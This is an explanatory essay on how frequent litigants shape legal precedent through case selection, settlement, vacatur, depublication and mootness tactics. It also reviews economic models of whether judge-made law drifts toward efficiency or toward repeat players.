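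Dutz and colleagues found that an advocate can benefit even from a case it loses. Suppose an advocate wants defendants to win 90 percent of cases and plaintiffs to win the rest, while the high court holds the opposite view of every case. There are no precedents yet, and the lower courts at first favor plaintiffs in every case. The advocate brings one of the few cases it thinks the plaintiff should win, and the high court rules for the defendant. With no other precedent to follow, the lower courts now favor defendants in every case, which is what the advocate wanted in 90 percent of them. Real judges would be unlikely to apply one ruling so broadly, because they can explain why the facts of a new case are different.

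They also found that choosing the best case one at a time can cause lasting error. Suppose that a litigator wants the boundary at 0.6, while the high court would put it at 0.7. Again there are no precedents, and the lower courts favor plaintiffs everywhere. Litigating a case at 0.58 looks like an improvement, because the high court rules for the defendant and the lower courts then favor defendants everywhere. The litigator would consider 40 percent of cases wrongly decided instead of 60 percent.

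But the litigator can no longer get the boundary it wants, at 0.6. The high court will rule for a plaintiff only above 0.7, so the midpoint between 0.58 and any such case is above 0.64. A litigator who planned ahead could have brought cases at 0.45 and 0.75, which would have put the boundary at 0.6. Planning two cases ahead is not always enough, because sometimes any single case would make the litigator's position worse, but several together would produce the rule it wants.

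Litigators usually have to choose from real disputes, and even 20 available cases can form more than a million different sets. For the one-dimensional model, Dutz and colleagues developed a procedure that finds the best set by working along the line from left to right and reusing earlier results. The number of main calculations grows only with the square of the number of cases, so 20 cases require roughly 400.

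In a second version, several numbers describe each case, and the lower courts separate wins from losses with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, placed as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. If the litigator can bring any case it likes and the earlier precedents agree with the high court's current rule, two cases are enough to produce any achievable rule. The litigator brings one case from each side of the line it wants, at equal distances from that line and closer together than any other two opposing precedents. The lower courts then draw the line halfway between the two cases.

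Many goals are not achievable, however. The litigator's rule must weigh the facts in broadly the same direction as the high court's, which geometrically means that the angle between the two rules is less than 90 degrees. It must also not contradict existing precedents, and those precedents must not lie too close to the line the litigator wants.

Older precedents may also conflict with the high court's current view, perhaps because new judges have joined it. In the model, the court discards old rulings only when no straight line can fit both them and a new decision, and it discards no more than necessary. Establishing an achievable rule may then take more cases, but never more than 2*d* + 1, where *d* is the number of facts that describe a case. With ten facts, the limit is 21 cases.

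Dutz and colleagues call their model highly stylized and do not claim that it describes American courts. They assume that the litigator knows exactly how the high court will rule and that chance plays no part. In their model, the high court also hears every case the litigator brings, whereas the Supreme Court turns away most petitions.

The high court in the model gives no reasons either. A real court deciding the case at 0.39 might explain that the plaintiff fell just short of what the law requires. Lower courts would then know the boundary was close to 0.4, and the defendant would gain much less from choosing that case.

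The model also has no rival litigators. In the first example, a plaintiff with a case at 0.41 could take it to the high court and win. The nearest opposing precedents would then be 0.39 and 0.41, and the boundary would move back to 0.4. To keep its advantage, the defendant would have to settle with every plaintiff between 0.4 and 0.595 who was prepared to go to the high court, including any who cared more about the rule than the money.

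## Limiting the effect of a lost case

A company that settles its weak cases and fights its strong ones will still lose some of them. A lost appeal can leave a binding precedent, and even a lost trial can hurt the company later through issue preclusion, which usually bars a party from relitigating a question it has already fought over and lost. Sometimes people who had no part in the first lawsuit can also hold the party to that loss. A frequent litigant therefore has reason to keep spending after a defeat, to stop the ruling from affecting its other cases.

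### Paying to erase a judgment

Vacatur is a court order that cancels a judgment. *A History of Vacatur* (Johnson, 2026) compares it to voiding a check. Nobody can use a vacated judgment for preclusion, and a vacated appeals ruling no longer binds lower courts. The text usually stays in the law reports, though, and a later judge may still find it persuasive.

Suppose a jury finds that a manufacturer's heater was defective and awards an injured owner $100,000. Forty other owners have similar claims of $100,000 each. If the judgment stands, they will no longer have to prove the defect, which raises their average chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent and would cost the manufacturer another $1 million on average. The manufacturer appeals, then offers the winner $150,000 to join it in asking the court to vacate the judgment. She gives up a public finding in her favor and gets $50,000 more than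 the jury awarded. The other owners lose an average total of $1 million without being asked for their consent, and the courts may have to decide again whether the heater was defective.

The U.S. Supreme Court described a bargain of this kind in *Izumi Seimitsu Kogyo Kabushiki Kaisha v. U.S. Philips Corp.* (1993). Philips had lost a judgment of more than $89 million to Windmere. While its appeal was pending, Philips agreed to pay $57 million, and the two companies jointly asked the appeals court to vacate the judgment. Izumi, which had been Windmere's co-defendant at an earlier trial, tried to intervene. Izumi's lawyer told the Supreme Court that judges should refuse such requests to preserve a judgment's possible preclusive effect.

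The appeals court had refused to let Izumi intervene because it was not a party to the second trial. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether vacatur was proper, because Izumi had not properly asked it to review that refusal. So people outside a settlement may have no way to object to it. The $32 million discount is not a reliable measure of what the vacatur was worth, since Philips might have won its appeal. But the companies had not made their settlement depend on vacatur, so in this case they could settle without it.

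### The limits set in *Bonner Mall*

The practice of vacating rulings in moot cases, those with no live dispute left to decide, takes its name from *United States v. Munsingwear, Inc.* (1950). The government had accused a company of breaking price controls and sued for an injunction and damages. It lost on the injunction and appealed, but the price controls ended before the appeals court could rule, and the court dismissed the appeal as moot. The company then used the first judgment to defeat the claim for damages. The Supreme Court let that result stand because the government had never asked for the first judgment to be vacated. The Court added that the usual practice was to vacate a judgment when a case became moot on appeal, and lower courts came to rely on that remark.

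Courts also vacated judgments when the parties settled. Johnson traces the first such Supreme Court order to 1934. The Court examined the practice in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). A lender wanted to foreclose on an Idaho shopping mall, and the owner filed for bankruptcy. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the owner might be able to keep an ownership interest in the mall by putting in new money, even if its creditors objected. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the two sides settled, and the lender asked the justices to vacate the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Because that precedent governed bankruptcies across nine western states, a lender had an obvious stake in the rule itself. The federal government, the most frequent litigant, filed an amicus brief on the lender's side.

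The justices unanimously refused. They reasoned that a party that loses and then settles has chosen to give up its appeal, so it cannot complain that nobody reviewed the ruling. It made no difference that the winner had also agreed to settle. They also adopted Justice Stevens's view, from his dissent in *Izumi*, that precedents are valuable to the whole legal community and are "not merely the property of private litigants".

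The lender argued that vacatur encourages settlement and saves the courts work. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that it could also discourage earlier settlements, because a party that expects to be able to erase a defeat has less to fear from a trial. A settlement before trial also saves far more work than one during an appeal. The justices thought it impossible to tell which effect was larger. They also rejected the argument that erasing a ruling usefully keeps a difficult question open, because disagreement between circuits already provides enough debate. Public Justice's *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership*, a page by an advocacy group that filed a brief against vacatur, describes the old practice as letting wealthy repeat litigants buy and destroy decisions.

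*Bonner Mall* left an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which the Court did not define except to say that a settlement term calling for vacatur is not enough. In *ATSI Communications v. The Shaar Fund, Ltd.* (2008), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, refused a joint request for vacatur even though the settlement depended on it. The Eleventh Circuit was more permissive. JD Supra reports that its judges had ordered two insurers into mediation a second time, and the insurers settled on condition that the trial judge vacate his orders. He refused, and the Eleventh Circuit held that he had misapplied *Bonner Mall*. According to *Canceling Appellate Precedent* (Tucker and Risch, 2025), the court reasoned that a settlement also serves the public by freeing the courts for other work.

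Trial judges have more freedom than appeals courts to vacate a judgment. *Bonner Mall* allows an appeals court to send a case back so that the trial judge can consider vacatur under Rule 60(b), which lets a judge release a party from a final judgment. The Ninth Circuit lets trial judges weigh the competing interests without finding exceptional circumstances. A company that cannot get a judgment vacated on appeal may therefore still succeed in the trial court. Vacatur there can protect the company from preclusion, but a trial judge cannot erase an appeals court's precedent.

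Appeals judges still disagree about what counts as giving up an appeal. In 2025 the federal government cut about $400 million of Columbia University's funding, and two faculty unions sued to restore it. A trial judge dismissed their case, mainly because the grants belonged to Columbia. While the unions were appealing, Columbia settled with the government and got most of the money back. The unions then dropped their remaining claims and joined the government in asking the appeals court to vacate the trial judge's decision.

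In *American Association of University Professors v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026), two of the three Second Circuit judges agreed to vacate the judgment against the unions because a deal made by others had achieved the unions' main aim. They reasoned that otherwise a party that won at trial could give the loser most of what it wanted and still leave it bound by the judgment. Judge Menashi dissented. The unions had insisted after the deal that their case was still alive, so in his view they had abandoned it by choice, as a settling party does.

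A party that lost a ruling can offer its opponent something other than money in return for not opposing vacatur. In *Chapman v. Doe* (2023), a young woman sued a court clerk who refused to let her ask a judge for permission to have an abortion unless her parents were notified. An appeals court ruled that the clerk was not immune from the suit. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, the two sides agreed to drop the case, and the Court vacated the immunity ruling. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that the clerk had apparently agreed to the dismissal on condition that the plaintiff would not oppose vacatur.

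### California's stipulated reversals and depublication

The California Supreme Court took the opposite approach to *Bonner Mall* in *Neary v. Regents of University of California* (1992). A cattle rancher had won a $7 million libel verdict against the University of California and three of its veterinarians. The two sides settled during the appeal and asked the appeals court to set the judgment aside. The Supreme Court held that parties are generally entitled to such a "stipulated reversal" unless extraordinary circumstances count against it. The majority reasoned that courts exist mainly to resolve disputes for the parties, and that a trial judgment sets no precedent. But preclusion can still make a trial judgment valuable to people who were not part of the case.

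Appeals judge J. Anthony Kline wrote in a 1997 dissent that he would not apply *Neary*, though he admitted that it required him to grant the request before him. The California Commission on Judicial Performance (1998) brought disciplinary charges against him over the dissent but later dropped them.

In 1999 the state legislature reversed the presumption. An appeals court may now grant a stipulated reversal only if it finds no reasonable possibility of harm to the public or to people outside the case. It must also find that the parties' reasons outweigh both the damage to public trust and the risk that fewer people will settle before trial. In the heater example, the first condition should be enough to block the deal if the judges learn about the other forty owners, but neither party has much reason to tell them.

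California's highest court can also remove a precedent without changing who won. It does this through depublication, an order that an appeals court's published opinion no longer count as published, so lawyers generally cannot cite it in other California cases. Anyone may request depublication, including a trade association or an insurer that had no part in the case, so a repeat player can attack a precedent from somebody else's lawsuit. The court does not have to give reasons, and under its rules, the order does not count as a view on whether the opinion was right.

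A depublished opinion leaves a gap in the printed reports. Justia's entry for *West Davis Community Assn. v. Regents of University of California* has a March 1992 note that pages 191 to 205 were "Deleted on direction of Supreme Court". Its entry for *Favish v. Regents of University of California* has a similar note from 1996. The university was a party to both cases, as it was in *Neary*, but the notes do not show who asked for depublication.

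Defenders of depublication point out that a high court can fully review only a few cases a year, and that depublication stops doubtful reasoning from spreading while taking little of the court's time. It also leaves the judgment in place, so the losing party has less to gain from it than from vacatur. But a full reversal comes with an explanation that lawyers can use and critics can answer. A depublication order leaves them to guess whether the justices objected to the result, the reasoning or a single careless sentence.

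### Ending a case by changing conduct

A defendant can also end a case without the plaintiff's agreement by stopping whatever the plaintiff complained about. If nothing remains for a court to order, the case is moot and the judges may not rule on it. Under the voluntary-cessation doctrine, federal courts require the defendant to show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to happen again. Without this rule, a defendant could stop when sued, get the case dismissed and start again.

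The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued over his placement on the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights. *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) recounts that the FBI took him off the list and promised not to put him back on it "based on the currently available information". The justices unanimously let his lawsuit continue. The government might return him to the list if he did similar things again, so its promise did not settle whether its original conduct was lawful.

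Governments have often done better when they changed a written rule. New York City barred licensed gun owners from taking their handguns to second homes or shooting ranges outside the city. The city won in the Second Circuit, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The city then loosened the rule, and the state passed a law allowing such trips. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), the justices held that the owners' challenge to the old rule was moot and vacated the Second Circuit's decision. The city lost a favorable precedent but avoided a ruling that could have restricted gun laws nationwide.

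Justice Alito argued in dissent that the majority had let the city manipulate the Court's docket. The city's supporters could answer that the owners had got what they sued for, and that a court should not write rules for a dispute that is over. The city gained only two years, because in 2022 the same association won a broader ruling in a different case, *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*.

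Plaintiffs can protect themselves by asking for damages, because a policy change does not compensate them for past harm. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that even a claim for one dollar can prevent such a case from becoming moot. Asking for damages is less useful against the federal government, which is immune from many such claims.

A change of president can moot many cases at once. In *Texas v. Biden*, the Fifth Circuit upheld an executive order that set a minimum wage for workers on federal contracts. President Trump rescinded the executive order in March 2025, before the ruling formally took effect, and the judges vacated their opinion. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*, the D.C. Circuit vacated an order blocking the Trump administration's pause on federal grants because the budget office had withdrawn the memorandum behind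 the pause.

In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) vacated a Sixth Circuit ruling against Tennessee. The federal health department had taken back a family-planning grant because the state would not give information about abortion providers to patients who asked for it. Bloomberg Law's *Top Court Vacates Ruling in Tennessee's Family Planning Case* (2026) reports that the department made the case moot in 2025 by restoring the money. According to Courthouse News, Tennessee still wanted the ruling vacated because it gave agencies broad power to attach conditions to grants. This kind of vacatur is the easiest to defend, since the loser wanted to continue the case and its opponent ended it. The usual reason, according to the *National Law Journal* (2006), is that a winner should not be able to protect its victory from review by making the case moot.

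Plaintiffs can try the same tactic. Lindsay Hecox, a transgender student, had won a ruling against Idaho's ban on transgender women in women's sports. After the Supreme Court took the case, she dropped her claims permanently. Her *Suggestion of Mootness* (2025) asked the justices to vacate the ruling she had won, which would have given up a precedent in one circuit to avoid the risk of a national defeat. Idaho's *Response to Suggestion of Mootness* (2025) called this an attempt to stop the Court from deciding an urgent question.

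The tactic failed because Hecox did not control the other lawsuits, including a West Virginia case about a similar ban that the Court had also taken. According to Gay City News' *Supreme Court rules states can bar trans girls and women from … sports* (2026), the Court concluded in June 2026 that Hecox's case was moot, but it upheld both states' laws.

### How often the Supreme Court erases rulings

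Tucker and Risch counted the Supreme Court's vacaturs under *Munsingwear*. The Court granted 21 between 1994 and 2016, about one a year. Since 2017 it has granted about four a year, and it had matched the earlier total by early 2023. In the recent period, the party that had lost below made 78 percent of the requests.

Of the 21 earlier cases, six became moot because of something the government did, and five because the winner dropped its claims after the loser went to the Supreme Court. Later court rulings ended four, and circumstances outside the parties' control ended the other six. Somebody's choice therefore ended the dispute in more than half of the cases. The count does not show how often anyone made that choice to get rid of a precedent, and it leaves out vacaturs by lower courts.

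Sixteen of the 21 vacaturs erased rulings that the researchers classified as liberal, and the share is higher among recent vacaturs. Tucker and Risch conclude that the result depends almost entirely on the ideology of the ruling, but their evidence for such a strong claim is limited. They acknowledge that the first Trump administration and the COVID-19 pandemic produced many lawsuits over temporary policies. Liberal plaintiffs had won many of those cases, so when the policies ended, the rulings that could be erased were mostly liberal.

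Johnson's objection applies whatever the justices' politics. The usual defense of vacatur is that a loser should not be bound by a ruling it could not appeal. But most of these losers have already had one appeal, and the Supreme Court rejects nearly every request for another. A party may therefore escape a ruling only because its case became moot a month before the Court would probably have rejected its petition. Johnson suspects that the practice serves mainly to remove precedents the justices dislike. His example is the 2009 sale of the bankrupt carmaker Chrysler. The Court let the sale go through and then, once nobody could undo it, vacated the appeals ruling that had approved the sale.

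### When one loss counts everywhere

For a long time, only the parties to a lawsuit could benefit from preclusion. If a patent owner sued one manufacturer and a court held the patent invalid, the owner could still sue another manufacturer over the same patent. The Supreme Court ended this in *Blonder-Tongue Laboratories v. University of Illinois Foundation* (1971). A patent owner that had a full and fair chance to defend its patent and lost is now bound by that result in later suits against anyone else. This is called nonmutual issue preclusion because the new opponent can use the old judgment but would not have been bound by it if the patent owner had won.

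*Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979) extended the idea to plaintiffs. The Securities and Exchange Commission had proved in court that Parklane sent its shareholders a misleading statement about a merger. The Supreme Court let shareholders who were suing over the same statement rely on that finding. Parklane could still dispute whether the statement had harmed the shareholders, but not whether it was misleading.

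Under this rule, a defendant that loses a case can be bound by that finding in every later case, but a defendant that wins cannot use the victory against people who have not yet had a chance to litigate. The law professor Brainerd Currie showed the danger with an example that the Court repeated in *Parklane*. A railroad accident injures 50 passengers, who sue separately. The railroad wins the first 25 trials and loses the 26th. If preclusion applied automatically, the remaining 24 passengers would all win because of one verdict that conflicts with 25 others.

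Suppose the railroad has a 10 percent chance of losing each trial. Without preclusion, it should expect to lose 5 of the 50 cases. If its first loss decided every later case, it should expect to lose about 41, because on average it would win about nine trials before that loss. Passengers would also have a reason to let others sue first, since they could benefit from another passenger's win without being bound by a loss.

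*Parklane* therefore left the decision to trial judges. They should usually refuse preclusion if the plaintiff could easily have joined the first lawsuit, if the defendant had little reason to fight it hard, if earlier judgments conflict, or if the defendant now has important procedural rights that it lacked before. In Currie's example, the 25 earlier wins would protect the railroad.

A loss in the first trial is more dangerous. If only that loss had preclusive effect, the railroad should expect to lose about nine cases overall, but it would have a 10 percent chance of losing all 50. It can reduce that risk by settling with the passengers who have the best evidence and trying a weak claim first. If it loses that trial, it can settle before the judge enters a final judgment, which usually prevents the other passengers from using the loss against it. Once the judgment is final, the railroad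 needs a court to vacate it.

Preclusion saves courts from trying the same question repeatedly and prevents a well-funded party from relitigating it until it finds a friendly jury. It also reduces a repeat player's ability to spread risk over many cases, which Galanter counted among the main advantages of repeat players. But under preclusion, a single mistaken verdict can do far more damage than it would if each case stood alone.

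### The federal government's exemption

The federal government, the largest repeat player, does not face this risk. *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) involved a Filipino veteran of the Second World War who had applied for American citizenship under a wartime law. He argued that the government had violated veterans' rights by withdrawing the official who handled applications in the Philippines. Other veterans had already won on that argument in a federal trial court, and the government had dropped its appeal. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mendoza could not use their victory, because only the parties who won a case can hold the federal government to an issue it lost there.

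The justices reasoned that the government is a party to far more lawsuits than any private litigant, and is often the only possible defendant on questions of national importance. If its first loss settled a question for all later cases, the Supreme Court would lose the benefit of seeing several appeals courts consider a difficult question. The Solicitor General would have to appeal almost every defeat, and a new administration could not reconsider its predecessor's legal position. These are reasonable arguments about unsettled law, but the rule they support also lets the government give up an appeal, avoid a precedent and make the same argument against the next person.

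Some agencies have gone further and refused to follow appeals court rulings in later cases, a practice called nonacquiescence. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration ended many people's disability benefits without evidence that their health had improved. It continued to do so in western states after the Ninth Circuit required such evidence. Recipients had to sue to benefit from the court's rule, so those who could not afford to sue lost their benefits. In 1984, Congress required evidence of improvement nationwide.

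The argument that several courts should consider a question supports letting an agency ignore one circuit's ruling in other circuits. The argument is much weaker inside the circuit that has already ruled, where the agency's only realistic hope is that the full court or the Supreme Court will change the rule.

For years, challengers could get around *Mendoza* with a universal injunction, an order that stops the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue such orders. An injunction may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Several judges had blocked President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, finding it probably unconstitutional. The government asked the justices to narrow those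 injunctions but not to decide whether the order was lawful, so it could win without risking a national precedent on citizenship.

Critics of universal injunctions had made much the same argument as Currie. They said the government might win in 25 courts, but a single loss in the 26th would stop its policy everywhere, and challengers could choose the judge. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the new rule lets the government keep applying an unlawful policy to everyone who has not sued. Under *Mendoza*, those people cannot rely on the earlier plaintiffs' victory.

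*CASA* left class actions available. Less than two weeks later, a federal judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class of affected children. A class action lets people who did not file suit benefit from a win, but a final judgment against the class generally binds them too.

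## Does case selection pull the law toward frequent litigants?

A company that settles its weak cases, appeals its strong ones and gets some of its defeats vacated should end up with better precedents than it would by chance. The law as a whole may not move in its favor, though, because opponents choose cases too and judges have their own views. Economists and law professors have modeled the combined effect since the 1970s, though they first asked whether judge-made rules tend to be efficient.

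In this literature, an efficient rule minimizes the total cost to everyone affected, regardless of who pays. If a pipe maker can prevent a leak for $300 and a builder would have to spend $500, the efficient rule makes the pipe maker responsible. Zywicki and Stringham (2010), in *Common Law and Economic Efficiency*, begin their review with Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge. Posner thought the common law tended toward efficient rules, and he credited judges for this. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the law professor George Priest each argued that litigants could produce efficient rules even if judges had no interest in efficiency.

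### Who bothers to challenge a rule

Rubin's answer depends on which parties expect to face the same rule again. *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change* (Fon, Parisi and Depoorter, 2005) describes his three situations: both parties have a stake in future disputes, only one does, or neither does.

A simplified formula captures the idea. Suppose that the current rule goes against one party. If a court overturned it, that party would save *A* in later disputes and its opponent would lose *B*. Both sides think a court would overturn the rule with probability *q*, and going to court would cost the two of them *C* more than settling. As in the earlier formula for choosing between settlement and trial, the money at issue in the present case drops out. They litigate only when

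*q* × (*A* − *B*) > *C*.

Suppose a pipe maker and a large construction company expect many more disputes over leaks. The current rule makes the pipe maker liable, so it will spend $500,000 on thicker pipes. The construction company could prevent the same leaks by spending $300,000 on more careful installation, so the rule wastes $200,000. Going to court has a 40 percent chance of overturning the rule, which makes a ruling worth $80,000 to the two companies together. That exceeds their $50,000 in legal costs, so they go to court. If the pipe maker loses, the same calculation applies to the next leak. The rule has about an 8 percent chance of surviving five such challenges.

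After the rule changes, the construction company wants the old one back. But a challenge is now worth only $120,000 to it, while the pipe maker would pay up to $200,000 to avoid the risk, so they settle and the efficient rule stays in place.

Now suppose the pipe maker faces homeowners who will each have one leak in their lives, instead of the construction company. The pipe maker can prevent the leaks for $300,000, and they would otherwise do $500,000 of damage, so the efficient rule is now to make the pipe maker liable. But the homeowner in court expects no future leaks, so *B* is zero. A challenge is worth $120,000 to the pipe maker, and it keeps challenging the rule until a court drops it. Later homeowners have no reason to spend money restoring the rule for others, and the pipe maker can settle with any who try. The law therefore moves toward the rule the repeat player wants, whether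 or not that rule is efficient. When neither side expects another dispute, they settle and the existing rule stays, even if it is inefficient.

This provides a mechanism for Galanter's prediction and relies on his assumption that one-shotters do not value the rule. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, accepted that litigation leads to efficient rules only if the parties in court equally represent everyone the rule will affect.

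Fagan and Khan (2024), in *Common Law Efficiency When Joinder and Class Actions Fail as Aggregation Devices*, are more optimistic. In their model, a rule that suits the two parties in court but is inefficient for a larger group keeps producing new lawsuits, so only a rule that is efficient for the whole group is stable. This result depends on plaintiffs continuing to bring those lawsuits to judgment, and a repeat player can often pay them to settle.

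### Bigger disputes and more trials

Priest argued that litigation can favor efficient rules even if neither party has a stake in future cases. In his account, inefficient rules cause larger losses, which lead to larger disputes that parties are less likely to settle. Under the Priest-Klein condition for going to trial, if a trial costs the two sides $40,000, they must disagree by more than 40 percentage points about the plaintiff's chance of winning a $100,000 claim, but only 25 points if the claim is for $160,000. Courts therefore review inefficient rules more often and have more chances to replace them, even if the judges dislike efficient results.

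Suppose courts review 10 percent of efficient rules and 20 percent of inefficient ones each year, and judges choose the new rule by tossing a coin. In the long run, two-thirds of the rules will be efficient. If judges instead choose the efficient rule in only 30 percent of reviews, the share falls to about 46 percent. That is still higher than the 30 percent that would result if courts reviewed every rule equally often.

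If judges decided cases by coin toss, 5 percent of efficient rules would still give way to inefficient ones every year. In *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges*, Cooter and Kornhauser (1980) concluded that without judicial insight the law keeps cycling between better and worse rules, with each in force for some fraction of the time. Case selection can make the best rule more common, but it cannot make the law settle on that rule.

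Priest's mechanism does not by itself favor repeat players, because an inefficient rule raises the stakes of a dispute no matter whom it harms. But a manufacturer that benefits from such a rule can weaken the mechanism by settling the large disputes that would otherwise bring the rule before a court.

### Precedent as an investment

In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), William Landes and Posner treated precedent as something litigants pay to produce. The parties pay for the case, but everyone with a similar dispute can use the ruling, so each litigant has too little reason to invest in setting a precedent.

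A litigant with a large share of future disputes has less of this problem. If a favorable ruling would save an industry $1 million and cost $150,000 to obtain, a company that expects 30 percent of the industry's disputes would gain $300,000, so it pays for the case. A company that expects 5 percent would gain only $50,000, so it waits for someone else to bring the case. Twenty companies of that size might all wait, unless a trade association splits the cost among them.

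Injured people can get a similar benefit from their lawyers. Suppose a lawyer expects 200 more cases of the same kind and takes a third of each award. A rule that adds $30,000 to the average award is worth $2 million to the lawyer, even if no client sues again. The lawyer can pursue such a rule by choosing which clients to accept.

Martin Bailey and Rubin added organized interests to the theory in *A Positive Theory of Legal Change* (1994). In a companion article, *The Role of Lawyers in Changing the Law*, they argued that lawyers' interests had shaped modern product liability law, which lets injured consumers sue manufacturers. This area of law is hard to explain with any simple theory of drift toward frequent litigants, because courts spent decades expanding manufacturers' liability even though manufacturers are typical repeat players and most injured consumers are one-shotters.

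Without coordination, claimants can damage one another's precedents. In the model that Fon and colleagues built, a plaintiff has a probability *p* of winning *W*, otherwise loses *L*, and pays litigation costs *C* either way. The plaintiff has a credible reason to sue only when

*p* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*.

If litigation is free, someone who stands to win $300,000 or lose $100,000 will sue if the chance of winning is above 25 percent. Many such claims will probably fail. The model assumes a legal system like Louisiana's, where only a consistent line of decisions carries weight, so a run of failures makes it harder for later claimants to win. If litigation costs $100,000, the plaintiff needs a chance above 50 percent. High costs usually hurt one-shotters, but in this model they can improve the precedents by keeping weak claims out of court.

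### What judges see and what they want

Zywicki observed that scholars had used litigants' choices to explain both the common law's early efficiency and its later move away from efficiency. Those choices alone therefore can't predict which outcome will occur, so Zywicki proposed also looking at the conditions under which judges supply rules.

According to Rubin's survey of judge-made law, Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that the rules already in force affect which disputes arise, so judges see a biased sample of cases and cannot move the law toward efficiency even if they want to.

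Suppose a court requires landlords to fence their swimming pools. Landlords who can do so cheaply put up fences, and nobody sues them. Those who end up in court are mostly landlords for whom fences are expensive, so a judge may conclude that fences cost more than they are worth. This bias can arise without anyone planning it, though a litigant can exploit it, as in the model by Dutz and colleagues.

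Judges also disagree about what the law should be, and plaintiffs can take advantage of that. Fon and colleagues describe an earlier model in which plaintiffs with marginal claims file before judges inclined to expand legal remedies. Those judges then set more of the new precedents, so remedies grow over time. In this model, the law drifts toward plaintiffs even if none of them cares about the legal rule itself.

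Opposing biases can also partly cancel out. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models judges who distinguish a precedent, leaving it in place but holding that it does not cover cases with some additional fact. In the model, biased judges distort the law, but each new distinction also makes it more precise, and the law improves on average.

The results are worse when judges replace precedents outright. *Overruling and the instability of law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) uses the example of a dog bite. Owners are liable if their dog's aggressiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold. Suppose neutral judges want the threshold at 0.5, judges who favor victims want 0.25, and judges who favor owners want 0.75. Overruling takes effort, so judges do it only if the precedent is more than, say, 0.3 away from their own preference. Neutral judges will then leave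 either biased threshold in place, while the biased judges overrule each other. Unless a neutral judge decides the first case, the threshold swings between 0.25 and 0.75.

Litigants who know the judges' sympathies make these swings worse. They appeal when the judges favor their position, whether or not the existing rule is efficient. If enough of them think their arguments are strong, someone eventually wins, and the law becomes as unstable as if overruling took no effort.

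Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that this instability also weakens Rubin's mechanism, because a precedent that the next court may discard is worth less to everyone. Suppose the pipe maker in the homeowner example would have saved $30,000 a year for ten years, for a total of $300,000. If it expects the new rule to last only two years, it stands to save $60,000, and a 40 percent chance of that is worth $24,000, less than the $50,000 in legal costs. Polarized courts can therefore reduce a repeat player's incentive to invest in precedent while giving it more opportunities to change the law.

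### A test on 461 construction cases

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) tested whether one legal rule had become stable over time. Under the economic loss rule, someone whose only loss is financial must generally rely on a contract and cannot sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in rain, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them unless the water also ruins something else, such as furniture. The researchers read all 461 state appellate decisions they could find on the rule in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005.

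Courts applied the rule in about 63 percent of these cases. In about 25 percent, they used an exception that most states accept, such as the one for fraud. In the other 12 percent, they used an unusual exception that other courts had rejected in similar cases. If the law had been converging, these unusual exceptions should have disappeared. Their share did fall, to about 10 percent by the mid-1990s, but then it rose again. Niblett and colleagues acknowledged that they would have reported convergence if they had written the paper ten years earlier. Posner, whose work had started the debate, thus co-authored evidence against the idea that commercial law reliably becomes efficient.

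The states also differed widely. New York courts made exceptions in 16 percent of cases and California courts in 53 percent. Neither the judges' estimated ideology nor how states chose them explained the differences. Courts in states with more of these cases used unusual exceptions less often, so experience with a rule may bring some stability.

The study also offers a rough test of whether powerful defendants are steering the law. The economic loss rule protects defendants, so such steering should make exceptions rare when homeowners or small builders sue powerful defendants. Courts used unusual exceptions in 17.6 percent of cases between a weak plaintiff and a strong defendant, compared with 7.4 percent when both sides were strong. Niblett and colleagues saw this as mild support for the idea that judges sympathize with weak plaintiffs. The rate was also 17.6 percent when a strong plaintiff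 sued a weak defendant, but there were only 34 such cases.

These figures are evidence against any strong, general drift toward powerful defendants. They are weaker evidence about frequent litigants, because the researchers sorted parties by rough economic power and did not count their lawsuits. The researchers argued that case selection could not distort their findings, since they read the rule directly from each opinion instead of inferring it from who won. That avoids the problem of misleading win rates, but not the effect of settlements. If a manufacturer settled with the most sympathetic homeowners, courts might never have written some exceptions, and those would not appear in any collection of opinions.

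### Opposed repeat players and new statutes

The drift argument is strongest when a repeat player faces scattered claimants who mainly want money and have no organization or specialist lawyers to pursue a better rule. The early disputes between carmakers and their dealers came close to these conditions, as did the family-leave cases Albiston studied.

In many commercial disputes, both sides seem to be strong. Niblett and colleagues classified 44 percent of the construction cases this way. If both sides are also frequent litigants, a side that wants to settle has to compensate the other for future losses as well as the present claim. Rubin's model then predicts that the law will move toward whichever rule costs the two of them less in total. Their customers may still be worse off, because neither side represents them.

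Legislatures can also change a rule that litigants have spent years obtaining. Florida, for example, passed a statute that lets property owners recover purely financial losses from builders who violate the building code, so the owners did not have to finance a test case. But repeat players can lobby too, and Rubin linked both litigation and legislation to the efforts of interest groups. A new statute can therefore correct a drift in the law toward repeat players or add to it, depending on who has organized to influence the legislature.

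## Building precedents in steps: the campaign against school segregation

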